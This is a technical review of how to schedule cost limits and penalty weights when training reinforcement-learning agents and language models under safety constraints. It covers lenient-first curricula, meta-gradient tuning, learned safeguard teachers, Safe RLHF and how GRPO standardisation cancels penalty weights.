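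Their practical rule picks the strictest limit under which at least half of the agent's recent attempts would have succeeded, but never one stricter than the true limit. If ten attempts all reached the goal, at costs of 2, 3, 5, 6, 8, 9, 12, 15, 20 and 30, the next limit is 8. If fewer than half reached the goal, regardless of cost, the rule chooses a limit that keeps all the successes. The rule needs no extra attempts because the program can check old ones against any limit.

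Over ten runs in grid worlds with lava, the rule did better than training at the final limit from the start. When the cost was the length of a language model's answers to arithmetic problems, a model trained with the rule correctly answered about 74% of problems within the length limit, compared with 61% for one trained at the final limit throughout. A preset exponential schedule did well in the grid worlds but was less reliable on the arithmetic problems, each of which had its own limit.

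Another reason to start with a lenient limit is that the agent's cost estimates are poor at first. Zhang and Guo (2025), in *Safety Modulation*, train a network to predict the remaining cost in an episode, and they reduce the reward as the predicted total approaches the limit. Early in training, wrong predictions can cancel rewards that the agent should have received. Zhang and Guo therefore start the limit at 50 and lower it linearly to its usual value of 25 over 50 epochs, or 1.5 million of the run's 10 million steps. Without this schedule, returns on the easier of two goal-reaching tasks were much lower early in training. On the harder task, which has more hazards, returns were significantly lower and more variable. Each version was run only three times. The moving target in the ADRC method also goes from lenient to strict, but this is to help the controller rather than the agent.

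An agent may get low returns under a strict cost limit because the limit stopped it from learning, or because no policy within the limit gets high returns. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026), which used a limit of 20 on every task, all four methods had returns near zero on the pushing and button tasks, and either explanation could apply. The grid-world and car experiments can separate the two explanations because their final limit was the same with and without a schedule.

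### When leniency backfires

A lenient start can teach the agent a solution that it later has to abandon. In another version of the river grid, the limit is a single tile, and the best permitted path goes around the water. Agents trained at that limit from the start found that path. Agents trained under any of the three preset schedules learned to cross the river and were still breaking the limit at the end of training. Agents trained under the adaptive schedule, with its added noise, did find the path around the water.

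Gradual tightening works when the best policies at successive limits are similar, so that each is a good starting point for the next. On the first grid, tightening the limit only makes the agent's path straighter. On the second, the safe path is a different route, and no small change to the unsafe path leads to it.

### Growing penalties

Classical optimisation has its own lenient-first tradition. A penalty method solves an easy problem with a small penalty coefficient, multiplies the coefficient by, say, ten, and solves again from the previous solution. The two-action example shows how this works with a quadratic penalty. The learner maximises

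$$0.4 + 0.6\,p - \frac{\rho}{2}\max(0,\ p - 0.25)^2,$$

and the best probability of the costly action is $0.25 + 0.6/\rho$, or 1 if that is smaller. It is 0.85 for $\rho = 1$, 0.31 for $\rho = 10$ and 0.256 for $\rho = 100$. The cost approaches the limit from above and never quite reaches it. As Belouadah and colleagues note, smooth penalties such as this one typically match the constrained problem exactly only as the coefficient goes to infinity. They add that large coefficients can make gradient estimates noisier and policies too cautious.

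At the solution for each stage, the penalty on one more unit of cost is $\rho$ times the violation, or $\rho \times 0.6/\rho = 0.6$. This is the correct weight from the first section, and it stays the same as $\rho$ grows. A linear weight that kept growing would pass 0.6 and rule out the costly action.

Classical penalty methods start with a small coefficient because a problem with a large one is hard to solve numerically, and solving the easier problem first provides a good starting point. This reason is unrelated to exploration. In most optimisation problems, the violations along the way occur only in a computer and harm nobody, so the classical method is a weak argument for leniency when a robot is learning in a real factory.

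*Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey, 2025) also uses a progressively increasing penalty. It adds an incentive that takes effect before the agent reaches the limit, because training is often unstable near the limit.

### Changing the learning rate as well

As the penalty grows, training steps need to be smaller. If the learner in the quadratic example moves $p$ by gradient steps with learning rate $\alpha$, each step taken above the limit multiplies the distance between $p$ and the solution by $1 - \alpha\rho$. If $\alpha$ exceeds $2/\rho$, the steps overshoot by increasing amounts. The learning rate must therefore stay below 0.2 at $\rho = 10$ and below 0.02 at $\rho = 100$. For the same reason, the adaptive primal-dual method described earlier reduces the policy's learning rate when dual ascent raises the weight.

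In *A Computational Method for Solving the Stochastic Joint Replenishment Problem*, Ata, van Eekelen and Zhong (2026) worked out a joint schedule for the penalty and learning rate by hand. They trained neural networks to estimate the cost of running a warehouse, with a penalty for breaking an inequality that the estimate must satisfy. They began with a low penalty and a high learning rate, trained until the loss levelled off, and then raised the penalty by a factor of about ten. Whenever training became unstable, they lowered the learning rate. They stopped raising the penalty when fewer than about 1% of simulated paths broke the inequality. After extensive experiments with this closed-loop procedure, they settled on a set of open-loop schedules, fixed in advance. On problems small enough to solve exactly, the ordering policies came within 1% of the optimum.

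Jing, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Local Constrained Bayesian Optimization*, give a joint schedule with a convergence theorem. Their method looks for the best input to an unknown function under constraints, and takes one gradient step per update instead of solving each penalised problem fully. The penalty coefficient and the step size at iteration $k$ are

$$\rho_k = k^{1/4}, \qquad \eta_k \propto k^{-1/2}.$$

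By iteration 10,000, the coefficient has risen to ten times its initial value and the step size has fallen to a hundredth of its initial value. Apart from errors in estimating the functions, the average squared violation over $K$ iterations shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{K}$. Halving the typical violation therefore takes about 16 times as many iterations.

The theorem assumes smooth functions, batches of measurements that keep growing, and constraints that always give a clear direction back to the permitted region. The experiments used batches of constant size and rescaled the gradients. One experiment tuned the 102 parameters of a controller for a running robot under a limit on energy use. Over ten runs of 1,000 evaluations, the method improved fastest at first and was the steadiest of those tested, though another method matched it for part of the run. Neither study trained an agent by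 reinforcement learning on a safety cost, so the particular numbers may not apply there. The link between penalty size and step size should still hold, because it comes from the shape of the penalised objective.

The penalty may also need to change with the amount of exploration. *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) examines agents trained with an entropy bonus, whose coefficient $\tau$ is the temperature. At a high enough temperature, the bonus overcomes any fixed penalty, so the penalty has to grow with the temperature. In the two-action example, the weight that keeps the cost at 0.25 is $0.6 + \tau \ln 3$, which is 1.70 at a temperature of 1, compared with the earlier 0.71 at 0.1. Many training runs start with a lot of exploration and reduce it later, so the weight needed to maintain a constant limit falls over time.

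### Choosing a direction

Starting with a strict limit makes sense when violations during training do real harm and the agent can still earn some reward under it. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) illustrates the trade-off, though its agents have a hard safety rule instead of a penalty and each safety budget stays constant. In one of its settings, cutting the budget from $10^{-1}$ to $10^{-3}$ reduced average crashes during training from 124 to 0.3, while the test return fell only from 10.2 to 9.4. In some other settings, the budget made almost no difference.

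Starting with a lenient limit makes sense in a simulator, where violations do no harm, if the agent learns little or nothing at the true limit. The benefit seems largest on tasks crowded with hazards. In Zhang and Guo's runs, the lenient start mattered mainly in the early stages of the easier task but throughout the harder one. Simmer's Safety Gym tests used the easier level, where agents could evidently learn something under a limit of 10. Sootla and colleagues assumed that the task was solvable at every limit, and the first river grid shows what can happen when a learner cannot find the solution.

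These studies don't directly compare rising and falling limits. Sootla and colleagues compared a rising limit with a constant one, Shperberg and colleagues compared a falling limit with a constant one, and the two studies used different tasks and learners. A fair comparison would require training the same learner on the same tasks with rising, constant and falling limits that all end at the same value after the same number of steps, and reporting the overshoot during training as well as the final return.

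Until someone runs it, a designer can get some guidance from a short trial at the strict limit. If the agent's return climbs, a strict start is workable. If the agent just stands still, it probably needs a looser limit or an easier environment. *Safety-Prioritizing Curricula for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Koprulu, Simão and colleagues, 2025) takes the second option, starting the agent on tasks where it commits few violations, even if these offer less reward. Compared with other ways of ordering the tasks, this gave the fewest violations during training and optimal final performance. *Making Reinforcement Learning Safer via Curriculum Learning* (Toonen and Simão, 2025) similarly moves agents from safer environments to the safety-critical one. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Curriculum Induction* (Turchetta, Kolobov and Shah, 2020) adds an automatic teacher that chooses safeguards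 for the agent as it learns.

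## Learning the schedule from training runs

Simmer and most of the other rules above require the designer to decide in advance which way the limit should move. A program could instead learn this from data. It can learn within a single run by adjusting a setting according to the results of recent updates, as Q Simmer does with its table of values. This adds little computation but captures mainly immediate effects. A meta-level controller trained on many complete runs and then applied to new ones can also capture delayed effects, but each of its training examples requires a whole run.

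### Differentiating through an update

Suppose the inner learner takes one gradient step on the penalised objective, with learning rate $\alpha$. Its parameters move from $\theta$ to

$$\theta' = \theta + \alpha\,\big(\nabla J_R(\theta) - \lambda\,\nabla J_C(\theta)\big).$$

The new parameters depend on the weight $\lambda$, and so does any measure of success $M$ that a program computes from them. By the chain rule,

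$$\frac{dM}{d\lambda} = -\alpha\,\nabla M(\theta')\cdot\nabla J_C(\theta).$$

This quantity is a meta-gradient. If it is positive, moving the policy towards lower cost would improve $M$, so the program raises the weight slightly. The program usually computes $M$ on a fresh batch of data so that the weight does not adapt to noise in the batch just used to update the policy. The same method works for any setting that affects the update smoothly, such as a learning rate or an exploration bonus.

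In the gradual version of the two-action example, one step changes the probability of the penalized action from $p$ to $p' = p + \alpha(0.6 - \lambda)$. Let $M$ be the reward minus $\kappa$ times the violation. While $p'$ is above the limit of 0.25, the meta-gradient $dM/d\lambda$ is $\alpha(\kappa - 0.6)$. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\kappa = 1$, this is 0.04, so the weight $\lambda$ rises. Below the limit, the meta-gradient is $-0.06$, so the weight falls. This resembles dual ascent, except that the size of the violation doesn't affect how fast the weight changes.

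But with $\kappa = 0.5$, the meta-gradient is $-0.01$ even above the limit, so the penalty weight keeps falling until the learner takes the penalized action every time. As in the outer problem, the designer still has to choose a suitable $\kappa$, which here must be above 0.6, the correct penalty weight.

### Tuning the weight's learning rate

Calian, Mankowitz and colleagues (2020), in *Balancing Constraints and Rewards with Meta-Gradient D4PG*, use a meta-gradient to adjust the penalty indirectly, by tuning the learning rate of dual ascent. Their method, MetaL, is intended for cases where no policy can meet the limits because they were set wrongly, and where violations, such as using too much energy, are undesirable but not catastrophic.

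MetaL writes the weight's learning rate as $\eta = \eta_0 e^{a}$, which stays positive whatever the value of the adjustable number $a$. In each iteration, dual ascent first updates the weight. The critic, a network that predicts future penalised reward, then trains on a batch of experience with the new weight, and the policy trains on the critic's predictions. Finally, the program measures the critic's error on a second batch and changes $a$ to reduce the squared error:

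$$a \leftarrow a + 2\beta\,\delta\,c\,\eta\,\big(J_C - d\big)\,\big(1 - 2\alpha_c\,\nabla Q'\cdot\nabla Q\big).$$

Here $\beta$ is the learning rate for $a$, $\alpha_c$ is the critic's learning rate, and $Q$ and $Q'$ are the critic before and after its update. The error $\delta$ is positive if a step turned out better than the critic predicted, and $c$ is the cost of that step. If the critic learns slowly enough, the last factor is positive, so while the cost is above the limit, $\eta$ rises if costly steps turned out better than predicted and falls if they turned out worse.

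The measure of success is therefore the critic's accuracy, which does not directly include return or violations. Calian and colleagues argue that the policy needs an accurate critic to learn good actions. They also tried using the policy's loss as the measure, which gave the worst results, and the sum of both losses, which did no better than the critic's loss alone. These results support the choice in practice, but a penalty weight that makes future rewards easy to predict does not necessarily make the agent safe.

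They tested MetaL on four simulated tasks: swinging up a pole on a cart, and walking with a two-legged, a four-legged and a humanoid robot. They varied the limit and the difficulty of meeting it, and used eight seeds. The score was the return, which could be at most 1,000, minus 1,000 times the average cost above the limit. The averages over all settings were:

| Method | Return | Cost above the limit | Score |
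|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 928 | 0.49 | 433 |
| MetaL | 921 | 0.24 | 678 |
| Dual ascent | 648 | 0.17 | 479 |
| Fixed weight of 0.1 | 907 | 0.27 | 641 |
| Fixed weight of 1 | 684 | 0.17 | 512 |
| Fixed weight of 10 | 385 | 0.18 | 209 |
| Fixed weight of 100 | 315 | 0.20 | 119 |

MetaL had the best score, but dual ascent exceeded the limit by about 30% less. The score gave each unit of violation a weight of 1,000, and dual ascent would have scored higher than MetaL if that weight had been above about 3,700. The ranking therefore depends on how heavily violations are weighted, as in the two-action example.

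The fixed weight of 0.1 came within 6% of MetaL's score, even though the tested weights were a factor of ten apart and each was used for all four tasks. A finer sweep for each task would probably have narrowed or closed the gap. But the same weight failed completely on the humanoid in one of the settings where the limit was achievable, while MetaL did about as well as dual ascent there. MetaL's main advantage over a fixed weight seems to be that it needs less searching. A more flexible method from the same paper, in which a network rescales and shifts the penalised reward, did worse than MetaL.

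### When the limit is impossible to meet

If no policy meets the limit, dual ascent raises the weight forever. MetaL behaves differently because each change in $a$ is proportional to the learning rate $\eta$. If the rest of the expression stays constant and negative, $\eta$ falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of updates, so the weight grows only logarithmically and soon almost stops rising.

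On the cart task, Calian and colleagues found that with an achievable limit, the penalty weight's learning rate rose during the early violations and dropped once the cost reached the limit. When they made the same limit impossible to meet, the learning rate fell towards zero and the weight settled at a nearly constant value. The agent kept a reasonable return, whereas under dual ascent the return was poor because the growing penalty outweighed the task reward.

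This is sensible for a limit on energy use, but it would be alarming for a limit on injuries, because training stops enforcing the requirement without anyone having decided to relax it. The update also doesn't check whether the limit is achievable, so in principle the learning rate could fall to near zero when an agent is merely slow to learn. A designer who uses MetaL should probably treat a learning rate near zero as a warning and examine the limit.

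### Tuning the limit

*Meta SAC-Lag* (Honari, Soufi Enayati and colleagues, 2024) extends the approach to the limit. Its inner learner is SAC with a penalty weight, and meta-gradients tune both the limit and the strength of SAC's exploration bonus. Changing the limit changes the next penalty weight, which in turn changes the next policy, so the program can differentiate through both steps.

Surprisingly, the program moves the limit in the direction that makes the updated policy's penalised return worse. Honari and colleagues explain that the limit should reflect the policy's worst-case performance. The chain rule gives a more concrete description. To a first approximation, and ignoring the exploration bonus, the limit changes in proportion to

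$$-\big(\nabla J_R - \lambda\,\nabla J_C\big)\cdot\nabla J_C.$$

The bracketed term is the direction the policy is moving, so the limit rises while policy updates lower the cost and falls while they raise it.

This rule contains no figure that a person chose as acceptable. That is defensible in these experiments because the real aim was to have no failures, and every episode ended at the first one. The limit was a tuning setting, since it applied to a network's estimate of the discounted probability of failure. But if the limit represents a real requirement, learning it lets the program change that requirement.

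The results were mixed. Compared with the same learner under a hand-tuned constant limit, they were:

| Task | Return, constant limit | Return, learned limit | Failure rate, constant limit | Failure rate, learned limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid under a speed limit | 956 | 813 | 42% | 49% |
| Closing a drawer | 2.2 | 63.1 | 69% | 20% |
| Driving in a circle | 11.7 | 13.8 | 10% | 31% |
| Pushing a box without toppling it | −6.6 | 7.5 | 66% | 0.4% |
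| Turning an egg | 128.7 | 115.4 | 21% | 11% |

The learned limit gave the lowest failure rate of any method on three of the five tasks, but the constant limit had a lower failure rate and a higher return on the humanoid. The largest difference was on the box task, but the learned limit probably contributed little to it, because a variant with a constant limit and a tuned exploration bonus had a failure rate of 0.7% there and a slightly higher return. The drawer task is better evidence for the learned limit, because both other methods with a constant limit failed in at least 85% of episodes. The designer still had to choose the initial penalty weight for each task, and these weights ranged from 10 to 1,000.

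Honari and colleagues then trained a real robot arm to carry a mug of coffee and pour it into a cup, counting collisions and spills as violations. The arm learned the task without a reward for moving smoothly and performed comparably to policies trained in simulation. Making spills a constraint reduced jerky movements, although policies with extra reward terms succeeded more often. Honari and colleagues did not also train the arm under a constant limit, so the experiment shows that the method can run on real hardware but not that learning the limit helped.

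### How far ahead a meta-gradient looks

MetaL and Meta SAC-Lag both evaluate a setting by its effect on the next update. A program could differentiate through more updates, but the computation grows with each one, and the estimates become less reliable as the agent's data change. Designers therefore stop the calculation after a few updates. In the earlier three-epoch example, a high weight at the start helped only in the second and third epochs. A meta-gradient covering a single epoch would not capture that benefit.

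Ordinary meta-gradients also have almost no memory. They adjust a single number towards whatever has worked recently, without learning which values work in which circumstances. In *Meta-Gradients in Non-Stationary Environments*, Luketina, Flennerhag and colleagues (2022) tested the consequences in a grid world with two objects, one worth 1 and the other −1. The values swapped every 100,000 steps, so the agent had to explore again after each swap. The meta-gradient tuned the coefficient of an entropy bonus, which controls how much the agent explores.

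The learned schedule was almost constant for an actor-critic agent, which, like MetaL's inner learner, has a policy and a critic. This was not because the coefficient's learning rate was set too low, since higher rates in the same search performed worse. Luketina and colleagues then replaced the single number with a small network that received the average rewards of the last ten batches. With this context, the coefficient jumped after every swap and fell again as the agent improved. Total reward was 40% higher than with the best constant coefficient, compared with 6% higher without context.

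Context mattered less for a second kind of agent, which learned the values of actions. There, a meta-gradient without context earned three times the total reward of the best constant setting, and adding context brought a further gain of 8%. When the grid world switched among 1,000 versions, changing every 100,000 steps, a meta-gradient without context was no better than a constant setting, while one with context gained 11% to 13%. Including a record of the squares the agent had visited in the context made the results worse, probably because the record was large and contained little information about performance.

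The method that produced the figures above partly corrects the short-sightedness. It trains the agent for some extra updates, then adjusts the setting so that fewer updates would have brought the agent closer to the resulting policy. This lengthens the horizon without differentiating through the extra updates, but only by a few steps.

None of these environments had a safety cost. In constrained training, recent violations and changes in the cost would be obvious context, and PID control already uses both in hand-written formulas. MetaL's weight also responds to violations through dual ascent, so it would change even if the learning rate were constant. The results suggest that a program that learns a weight directly should receive recent violations and changes in the cost as inputs.

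### Controllers trained on complete runs

A controller that has seen many runs can learn delayed effects from experience instead of calculating derivatives, a general approach called dynamic algorithm configuration. Sabbioni, Corda and Restelli (2023), in *Stepsize Learning for Policy Gradient Methods in Contextual Markov Decision Processes*, observe that people rarely use it for reinforcement learning because it takes too much computation and data. Their own work and AutoMBPO, the method in *On Effective Scheduling of Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, are exceptions. Both schedule settings unrelated to safety, but they treat the training run as a decision process, as a penalty controller would.

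AutoMBPO steers an agent that learns a model of its environment and trains on a mixture of real experience and imaginary experience from the model. The components of its decision process, the hyper-MDP, are:

- **State:** the amount of real data so far, the errors of the model and the critic, the speed at which the policy is changing, the current return and the current settings.
- **Action:** raise, lower or keep the share of real data, the number of policy updates and the length of imaginary episodes, and decide whether to retrain the model.
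- **Reward:** the agent's average return, measured after every 1,000 real steps.

The controller is a network trained with PPO, and each of its episodes is a complete training run. To reduce noise, the program compares each run's returns with those of a run that used the original settings.

On six simulated robot tasks with ten seeds each, agents trained with the learned controller earned significantly more reward than agents with the original settings. In all six, the controller raised the share of real data as training progressed, which agrees with the paper's theoretical analysis. When the controller scheduled only this share, most of the benefit remained on almost all tasks, so a designer could copy that part of the schedule by hand. Results were worse when the controller's state left out the amount of real data and the model's error. A penalty controller would likewise depend on well-chosen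 measurements.

The paper also compared AutoMBPO with population-based training, which learns a schedule without a controller, and AutoMBPO performed better. In population-based training, ten agents trained side by side, starting with random settings. After each episode, the program replaced the weakest 20% with copies of the strongest 20%, including their networks, data and settings, or gave them new random settings. The sequence of settings that the best agent and its predecessors used forms a schedule. This approach needs no derivatives, but it only records what worked in one population and provides no rule for responding to a new agent.

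To schedule a safety penalty, the program would have to subtract an amount for violations from each agent's return before ranking the agents, because ranking by return alone would tend to favour agents with weak penalties. The bias towards short-term success described earlier would remain. All ten agents also commit violations while they train.

### Planning step sizes

Sabbioni and colleagues schedule the size of each policy update using a decision process called the meta-MDP. It covers a family of related tasks, such as balancing poles of different weights and lengths. The state contains the policy's parameters, the latest gradient and a description of the task. The action is the next step size, and the reward is the resulting change in return.

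The data came from training runs with random step sizes. A set of decision trees learned from these data to estimate the total future improvement after each choice of step size. The first round of fitting estimates only the immediate gain, and each further round extends the horizon by one update. A designer can therefore compare greedy and far-sighted controllers trained on the same data.

On the pole-balancing tasks, the greedy version chose large steps and improved faster at first. The best version planned five updates ahead, chose small steps, and overtook it. This is direct evidence that planning ahead can help in a real learning problem, though the problem was simple and the runs lasted only 15 updates.

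A golf task is closer to a safety problem. The agent loses 1 point whenever its putt falls short of the hole, but 100 points if the ball goes past it. With a constant step size, training either failed to converge or produced an agent that always putted too softly. With the learned schedule, agents consistently reached the best policy after about ten updates. The penalty stayed the same throughout, so changing the step size was enough to prevent excessive caution in this task.

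The learned schedule outperformed the best constant step size, two standard adaptive optimisers and a meta-gradient method on all four families of tasks, including a running robot with 108 policy parameters. However, Sabbioni and colleagues acknowledge that the state would become unwieldy for deep networks because it includes all the policy's parameters. They suggest compressing it or finding a few informative measurements.

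### A teacher that chooses safeguards

Turchetta and colleagues applied the idea to safety. Their teacher is a controller that chooses which of several safeguards protects a student agent at each stage of training. Each safeguard consists of a set of trigger states and a way of moving the student from them to safety. The student trains with PPO and its own adjustable penalty weights, which the teacher never sets.

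Being rescued by a safeguard doesn't directly reduce the student's reward, so the student might learn to rely on rescues. To prevent this, each safeguard has its own limit on rescues, and the student's penalty weight rises when rescues exceed that limit. If a student needs rescuing in at most 3% of episodes and has an accident despite the safeguard in at most 1%, then at most 4% of its episodes would end in an accident without the safeguard. A designer can therefore choose the two limits to add up to the acceptable accident rate.

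In the full decision problem, the state is the student's policy, but the teacher observes only the student's return and how far rescues exceed their limit. The teacher's action is to choose the next safeguard, and its reward is the improvement in the student's performance. Turchetta and colleagues simplified the problem to choosing a list of safeguards and when to switch between them, with one or two switches. The teacher switches once the return is high enough and the rate of excess rescues is low enough. With two switches, seven numbers describe the strategy. Bayesian optimisation tunes these numbers by training one student after another, using a statistical model fitted to past results to decide what to try next.

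The first test was a grid where students had to cross a frozen lake with many holes. A soft safeguard returned the student to its previous square, and a hard one sent it back to the start. Students with only the hard safeguard never explored far enough to reach the goal. Those with only the soft one stopped improving because it let them recover from mistakes in ways that the real task did not. The teacher learned to start with a soft safeguard and switch to the hard one, and its students did better than those with any single safeguard or none. This schedule was lenient at first but avoided the usual drawback of early accidents, because both safeguards prevented them.

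In the second test, students landed a spacecraft on rough ground. One safeguard allowed only a narrow approach path and the other a wide one. The averages for ten students were:

| Safeguard | Successful landings | Failures in the final test | Failures during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned sequence, narrow then wide | 88.4% | 10.5% | 1.6 |
| Narrow only | 72.4% | 30.0% | 1.0 |
| Wide only | 81.4% | 17.6% | 3.4 |
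| None | 90.1% | 7.9% | 1,229 |

The safeguards account for the thousandfold reduction in training failures, since either one alone also achieved it. The learned sequence improved the final policy, making it nearly as good as one trained without safeguards. A designer without reliable safeguards could not expect a similar reduction in failures from a schedule alone.

The conference reviewers of Turchetta and colleagues' paper generally liked the idea but questioned how much the teacher had to learn. One noted that with only one or two switches, a simple rule, such as switching at regular intervals, might have worked just as well. The researchers added a comparison with an earlier method that chooses safeguards by trial and error on a single student, and the learned teacher was faster. The reviewer replied that many other sequences might still perform well. A comparison with a few evenly spaced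 switches would have taken little work and answered this objection.

### Transfer to new students and tasks

A controller trained on many runs is much more useful if it works on new ones without retraining. Turchetta and colleagues tested their landing teacher on students with noisy sensors, which landed successfully 86.7% of the time, and on students with a smaller network, which did so 92.2% of the time. Both groups succeeded about as often as unprotected students of the same kinds and had fewer than three failures each during training. However, the task and the safeguards stayed the same.

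AutoMBPO's controller transferred between tasks. The researchers trained one controller on each of three simulated robots, a hopper, a walker and a running robot, and used it on the other two. In all six cases it did slightly worse than a controller trained on the target robot but clearly better than the original settings. Each controller had also learned from only the early part of a training run, usually the first third to half, and still worked for the rest.

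Sabbioni and colleagues tested their controllers on new tasks from the same families. They proved that if rewards and transitions vary smoothly within a family, a policy's returns on two similar tasks must be similar, which gives some reason to expect transfer. Their golf task violates this assumption because its reward jumps, but transfer still worked there. Safety costs often jump too, for example from 0 to 1 at the edge of a danger zone, so the theorem would not cover them.

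A controller that has learned to output a penalty weight of 2 on one task may be far off on another, because the correct weight grows with the scale of the rewards. The controller could avoid this by multiplying the current weight by some factor, as AutoMBPO does with its share of real data, or by working with rescaled gradients. Measurements such as return and cost would also need rescaling. None of the transfer experiments tested a penalty schedule, so it is unclear whether these corrections would be enough.

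### Repaying the training runs

Training AutoMBPO's controller took 100 to 200 runs per task. For the hopping robot, this took about 90 hours of computing, five to six times as long as one full run. *On Effective Scheduling of Model-based Reinforcement Learning* argues that a person could hardly find good settings in so few attempts.

Learning a schedule takes much more experience than training one agent. The hopper's controller learned from 100 shortened runs of 50,000 steps each, or 5 million steps in all, which is 50 times as many as a full run. Across the six tasks, this ratio ranged from 33 to 100. If the controller halved the steps needed for every later run, the hopper's designer would have to train another 100 agents to save as many steps as the controller used. This could be worthwhile for a laboratory that trains many similar agents in a simulator, but hardly for someone who needs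 one policy for one physical robot.

The frozen-lake teacher needed less training because it had so few parameters to tune. In the appendix, Turchetta and colleagues report that it learned from 30 students, 10 with random strategies and 20 with strategies that the optimiser proposed. Each student trained for 110,000 steps, for a total of 3.3 million. One reviewer complained that the published comparisons of training failures leave out these early students. Another thought that the students' worse experiences might matter ethically in real applications. Simmer, a method by Sootla and colleagues, adjusts the limit during the run by rules of thumb instead of training a teacher beforehand.

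In the landing task, the omission makes little difference to the number of accidents, because safeguards protected the early students too. At the wide safeguard's average of 3.4 failures each, 100 students would have had 340 failures in total, far fewer than a single unprotected student. A controller that learned to set penalty weights would have no such protection. It would have to try poor schedules to learn which ones were poor, and each could cause a full run's worth of violations, so it would have to learn in a simulator. Turchetta and colleagues suggest training a teacher in simulation and then using it with physical agents, but all their experiments were in simulation.

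## Safety penalties in training language models

Most of the experiments so far trained simulated robots. The same method applies to a language model, which writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The prompt and the text so far are the state, the next token is the action, and a complete answer is an episode. There is no simulator to count unsafe steps, so two other neural networks score the complete answer. A reward model rates how helpful it is, and a cost model rates how harmful it is. The language model then trains on the reward minus $\lambda$ times the cost.

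Answers generated during training don't reach users, so violations at that stage usually do little harm, and the final policy matters most. Training runs can also be very short, which leaves the penalty weight little time to adjust. Some of the runs described below last 100 updates or fewer, while Spoor and colleagues trained their robots for 1,750 epochs.

### Safe RLHF

Developers commonly train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and the language model learns to write answers that score well. A KL penalty keeps the language model close to the model it started from. In each comparison, people express a single preference that has to cover both helpfulness and safety, even though the two can conflict. For example, if a user asks how to become a serial killer, advice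 is more helpful than a refusal but much more harmful.

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Safe RLHF*, separated the two. Their annotators ranked answers once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness, and labelled each answer safe or unsafe after checking 14 categories of harm. The cost model $C$ learned from both the rankings and the labels. For a pair in which $y_1$ is the more harmful answer, it minimises

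$$-\log\sigma\big(C(y_1)-C(y_2)\big)-\log\sigma\big(s_1C(y_1)\big)-\log\sigma\big(s_2C(y_2)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ turns a number into a probability and $s$ is 1 for a harmful answer and −1 for a harmless one. The first term teaches the model to rank answers. The other two push harmful answers above zero and harmless ones below it. Without them, only differences between scores would matter, and a limit on the average score would have no clear meaning.

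The weight follows a variant of dual ascent:

$$\ln\lambda_{k+1}=\ln\lambda_k+\alpha\,\lambda_k\,(J_C-d).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the weight's learning rate, $J_C$ is a moving average of the cost, and $d$ is the limit. The weight can never reach zero, and it changes faster when it is larger. With $\alpha=0.01$ and a violation of 2, a weight of 1 rises by about 0.02 in one update, while a weight of 5 rises by about 0.5.

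Dai and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters in three rounds. They set the limit by hand each time:

| Round | Cost limit | Starting weight | Weight's learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 2 | −3 | 0.5 | 0.04 |
| 3 | −3 | 1 | 0.04 |

The share of harmful answers on the researchers' test prompts fell from 53% to 2.45%, and human judges also found the final model more helpful than the original. Each round used a newly trained cost model, so a limit of −3 may not have been equally strict in rounds 2 and 3, even though the limits resemble a lenient-first schedule. From the second round on, the researchers also added prompts written to provoke harmful answers from the latest model. The improvement reflects all of these changes as well as the penalty weight.

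They tested the weight more directly by training with seven fixed values from 0.01 to 100. Low values, 0.5 or less, and high values, 5 or more, both improved one objective at the expense of the other. Values of 1 and 2 gave a better balance but still did worse than the adjusted weight. This result supports adjustment more strongly than the robot experiments did, where fixed and adjusted weights reached roughly the same curve.

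However, the runs also seem to have differed in how they scaled the reward signal relative to the KL penalty. Safe RLHF divides its objective by $1+\lambda$ in a way that keeps the KL penalty at full strength whatever the weight. The fixed-weight runs, as described, used the undivided reward $R-\lambda C$. At a weight of 2, the combined signal was therefore three times as large relative to the KL penalty as in Safe RLHF, which let the model drift further from its starting point. A finer sweep between 1 and 5 with the same scaling would have been a fairer test, and it would have been feasible because one round of training took only 10 to 20 hours.

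### How GRPO cancels the weight

Safe RLHF trains with PPO, which needs a critic to predict future reward. Many developers now use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which does without one. The language model writes several answers to the same prompt, and each answer's penalised reward $r_i$ is compared with the others:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

The result, called the advantage, determines how much the update raises or lowers the probability of that answer. Dividing by the standard deviation puts easy and hard prompts on the same scale, but it can also cancel the penalty weight.

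Suppose four answers have equal reward and costs of 0, 0, 1 and 1. With a penalty weight of $\lambda$, their penalised rewards are 0, 0, $-\lambda$ and $-\lambda$, apart from a shared constant. The mean is $-\lambda/2$ and the standard deviation is $\lambda/2$, so the advantages are 1, 1, −1 and −1 whether $\lambda$ is 0.01 or 100.

Standardisation matters when a batch mixes different kinds of prompts. Answers to a dangerous request may differ mainly in harm, and answers to a harmless one mainly in helpfulness. Raising the safety weight from 1 to 10 should make the dangerous request count ten times as much relative to the harmless one, but after standardisation both count exactly as before. Dual ascent can then keep raising the weight without affecting the policy.

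If reward and cost both vary within a group, the weight still sets the balance between them, but it also changes how much the reward contributes. Take four answers with rewards 0, 1, 0, 1 and costs 0, 0, 1, 1. Raising the weight from 0 to 3 increases the standard deviation from 0.5 to 1.58, so one unit of reward adds only 0.63 units of advantage instead of 2.

The problem can affect methods designed for safety. *Distributional Alignment Games for Answer-Level Fine-Tuning* (2026) derives SAFETY-GRPO, in which the entire reward is the negative weighted cost and dual ascent changes the weight. Under ordinary standardisation, the weight on a single cost would cancel in every group, and with several costs only the ratios between their weights would matter.

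### Standardising reward and cost separately

*Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) standardises the reward and the cost separately and applies the weights afterwards. In the first four-answer example, the reward part becomes zero and the cost part becomes $\lambda$ for the safe answers and $-\lambda$ for the harmful ones, so changing $\lambda$ changes the penalty again. The weights for reward and costs always add up to 1, so raising the weight of one cost still lowers the other weights, but by a known amount that does not depend on the answers in the group.

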